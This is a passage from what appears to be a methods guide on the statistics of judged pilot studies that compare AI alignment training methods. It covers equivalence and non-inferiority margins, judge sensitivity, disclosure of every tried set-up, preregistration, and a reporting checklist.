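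With a split of 13 to 12, the 90% interval runs from −7 to +9 points, so the pilot can't show that the methods are equivalent within 5 points. If the methods truly perform the same and a quarter of prompts are discordant, a study needs about 860 prompts to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence within that margin. A 10-point margin requires about 210 prompts, but few teams would call a 10-point difference in safety unimportant.

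A poor judge makes false claims of equivalence more likely because it makes real differences look smaller. Given enough prompts, a judge that guessed at random would make any two methods look equal. The example judge has a J of 0.6, so to rule out a 5-point difference by human standards, the team would have to rule out a 3-point difference in the judge's verdicts, which takes about 2,400 prompts.

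Drug researchers have a similar worry about trials that find two treatments equivalent, and they call a trial's ability to detect a real difference "assay sensitivity." An alignment team can test this by adding a model that should do worse, such as the checkpoint before alignment training. A null result between A and B means very little if the judge can't tell this model from them, and even if it can, the team has shown only that the judge detects large differences.

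Sometimes a team only needs to show that a new method isn't much worse, perhaps because it is cheaper. This is a non-inferiority claim, and only the lower end of the interval matters. If the team had chosen a 5-point margin in advance, the example's actual result would support the claim, because the judged and corrected intervals both have a lower end of −1. The team could report that the model trained with B was no more than 5 points worse than the one trained with A on prompts of this kind. It would still need more training runs to make the same claim about the methods themselves.

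### Disclosing everything the team tried

In 2011, the psychologists Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn simulated experiments with no true effect. The simulated researchers could choose between two outcome measures, add participants after a first look at the results, adjust for gender, and drop one of three conditions. With all four options available, they found a significant result 61% of the time.

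A team running a judged pilot has at least as many choices. It can change the judge, the judge's instructions, the passing score and the treatment of refusals without generating any new answers. Suppose the team in the example tried three judges with two prompts each, and B's leads were 9, 7, 4, 3, 1 and −2 points. Reporting only the 9-point lead would make B look much stronger than reporting all six results would.

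NAAIMES recommends recording which settings evaluators tried, which they discarded and why they chose the final ones. For a pilot, this can be a short appendix table with a row for each set-up: the judge and its version, the prompt, the answers it graded, B's lead, and the reason for keeping or dropping it. The most important detail is whether the team made the choice before or after seeing which method the set-up favoured. It is good practice to drop a judge prompt because it passed nearly everything on a development batch, but not because it put A ahead.

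The table should also include abandoned training runs and checkpoints. If the team trained B three times and reported the best model, the comparison with a single run of A favours B even with a perfect judge.

ISED recommends openness by default, with exceptions for material that could help someone cause harm, such as working jailbreaks, and for test items that developers might train on. An alignment team with dangerous prompts can describe how it wrote them, give the number in each category, publish harmless examples in the same format, and share the full set with trusted reviewers. ISED also asks evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest. In a pilot, readers should at least know whether the people who chose the judge or graded the answers also developed method B.

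### A short preregistration

Preregistration means writing down the plan for a study before collecting the data. NAAIMES considers it best practice and includes drafting the report of the results in advance. The better paragraph above, with its numbers left blank, would make a good draft. For the example pilot, the rest of the plan could fit in a paragraph:

> The main question is whether the judge passes more of B's answers than A's. We will use 100 prompts, each from a separate scenario, with one answer per model. The attached file contains the judge's version, settings and prompt, including its rules for refusals. If a verdict is unreadable, we will ask for it once more and count it as a fail if it is still unreadable. We will report a Bonett-Price 95% interval for the difference in pass rates and a mid-p McNemar test. We will stop at 100 prompts whatever the result. One blinded rater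 will grade both answers to 30 prompts drawn at random. We will run a larger study unless the interval from the judge's verdicts rules out a 5-point lead for B. We will label all other analyses exploratory.

The stopping rule belongs in the report because extra prompts are so easy to add. If a team tests at 100 prompts, adds another 100 when the result isn't significant and tests again, its false-positive rate rises from 5% to about 8%. With five equally spaced tests, it reaches 14%. A team that wants to test early can use a sequential design, which sets a stricter significance cutoff for each test.

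A dated copy of the plan in a public registry or code repository lets readers compare it with the final report. Plans can change for good reasons, and Han and Kim provide a useful model by disclosing two changes to their registered study. Preregistration limits the team's freedom to choose a flattering analysis, but it doesn't correct judge bias.

### Reporting list

Bean and colleagues suggest publishing a completed checklist as an appendix, with an explanation for each skipped item. For a small judged pilot, the list could be:

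1. The behaviour under test, what counts as a pass, and which of the four claims the evidence supports.
2. The number and source of the prompts, and how many separate scenarios they cover.
3. The base model, the number of training runs and seeds per method, and the tuning effort for each.
4. The number of answers per prompt and the sampling settings.
5. The judge's version, settings and full prompt, with the rules for refusals, ties and unreadable verdicts.
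6. Any family connection between the judge and the models, their training data or their feedback.
7. The average answer length for each method and, for head-to-head judging, how the team handled answer order.
8. The four counts for pass/fail grades (both pass, only A, only B, neither), or the wins, losses, ties and flips for head-to-head judging.
9. The difference in percentage points with a 95% interval, the method behind the interval, and the sources of uncertainty it covers.
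10. The number of human-graded prompts, how the team chose them, whether the raters were blind to the method, and how the team combined their grades.
11. The judge's sensitivity and specificity for each method, with intervals.
12. The estimate corrected with human grades, next to the raw one.
13. Every judge, prompt, scoring rule, checkpoint and training run the team tried, with the results.
14. The plan the team fixed in advance, and any later changes.
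15. For a claim of equivalence or non-inferiority, the margin, the reason for it, and evidence that the judge can detect a difference.
16. Conflicts of interest, and anything the team withheld for safety.
17. The decision about a larger study, and the rule behind it.
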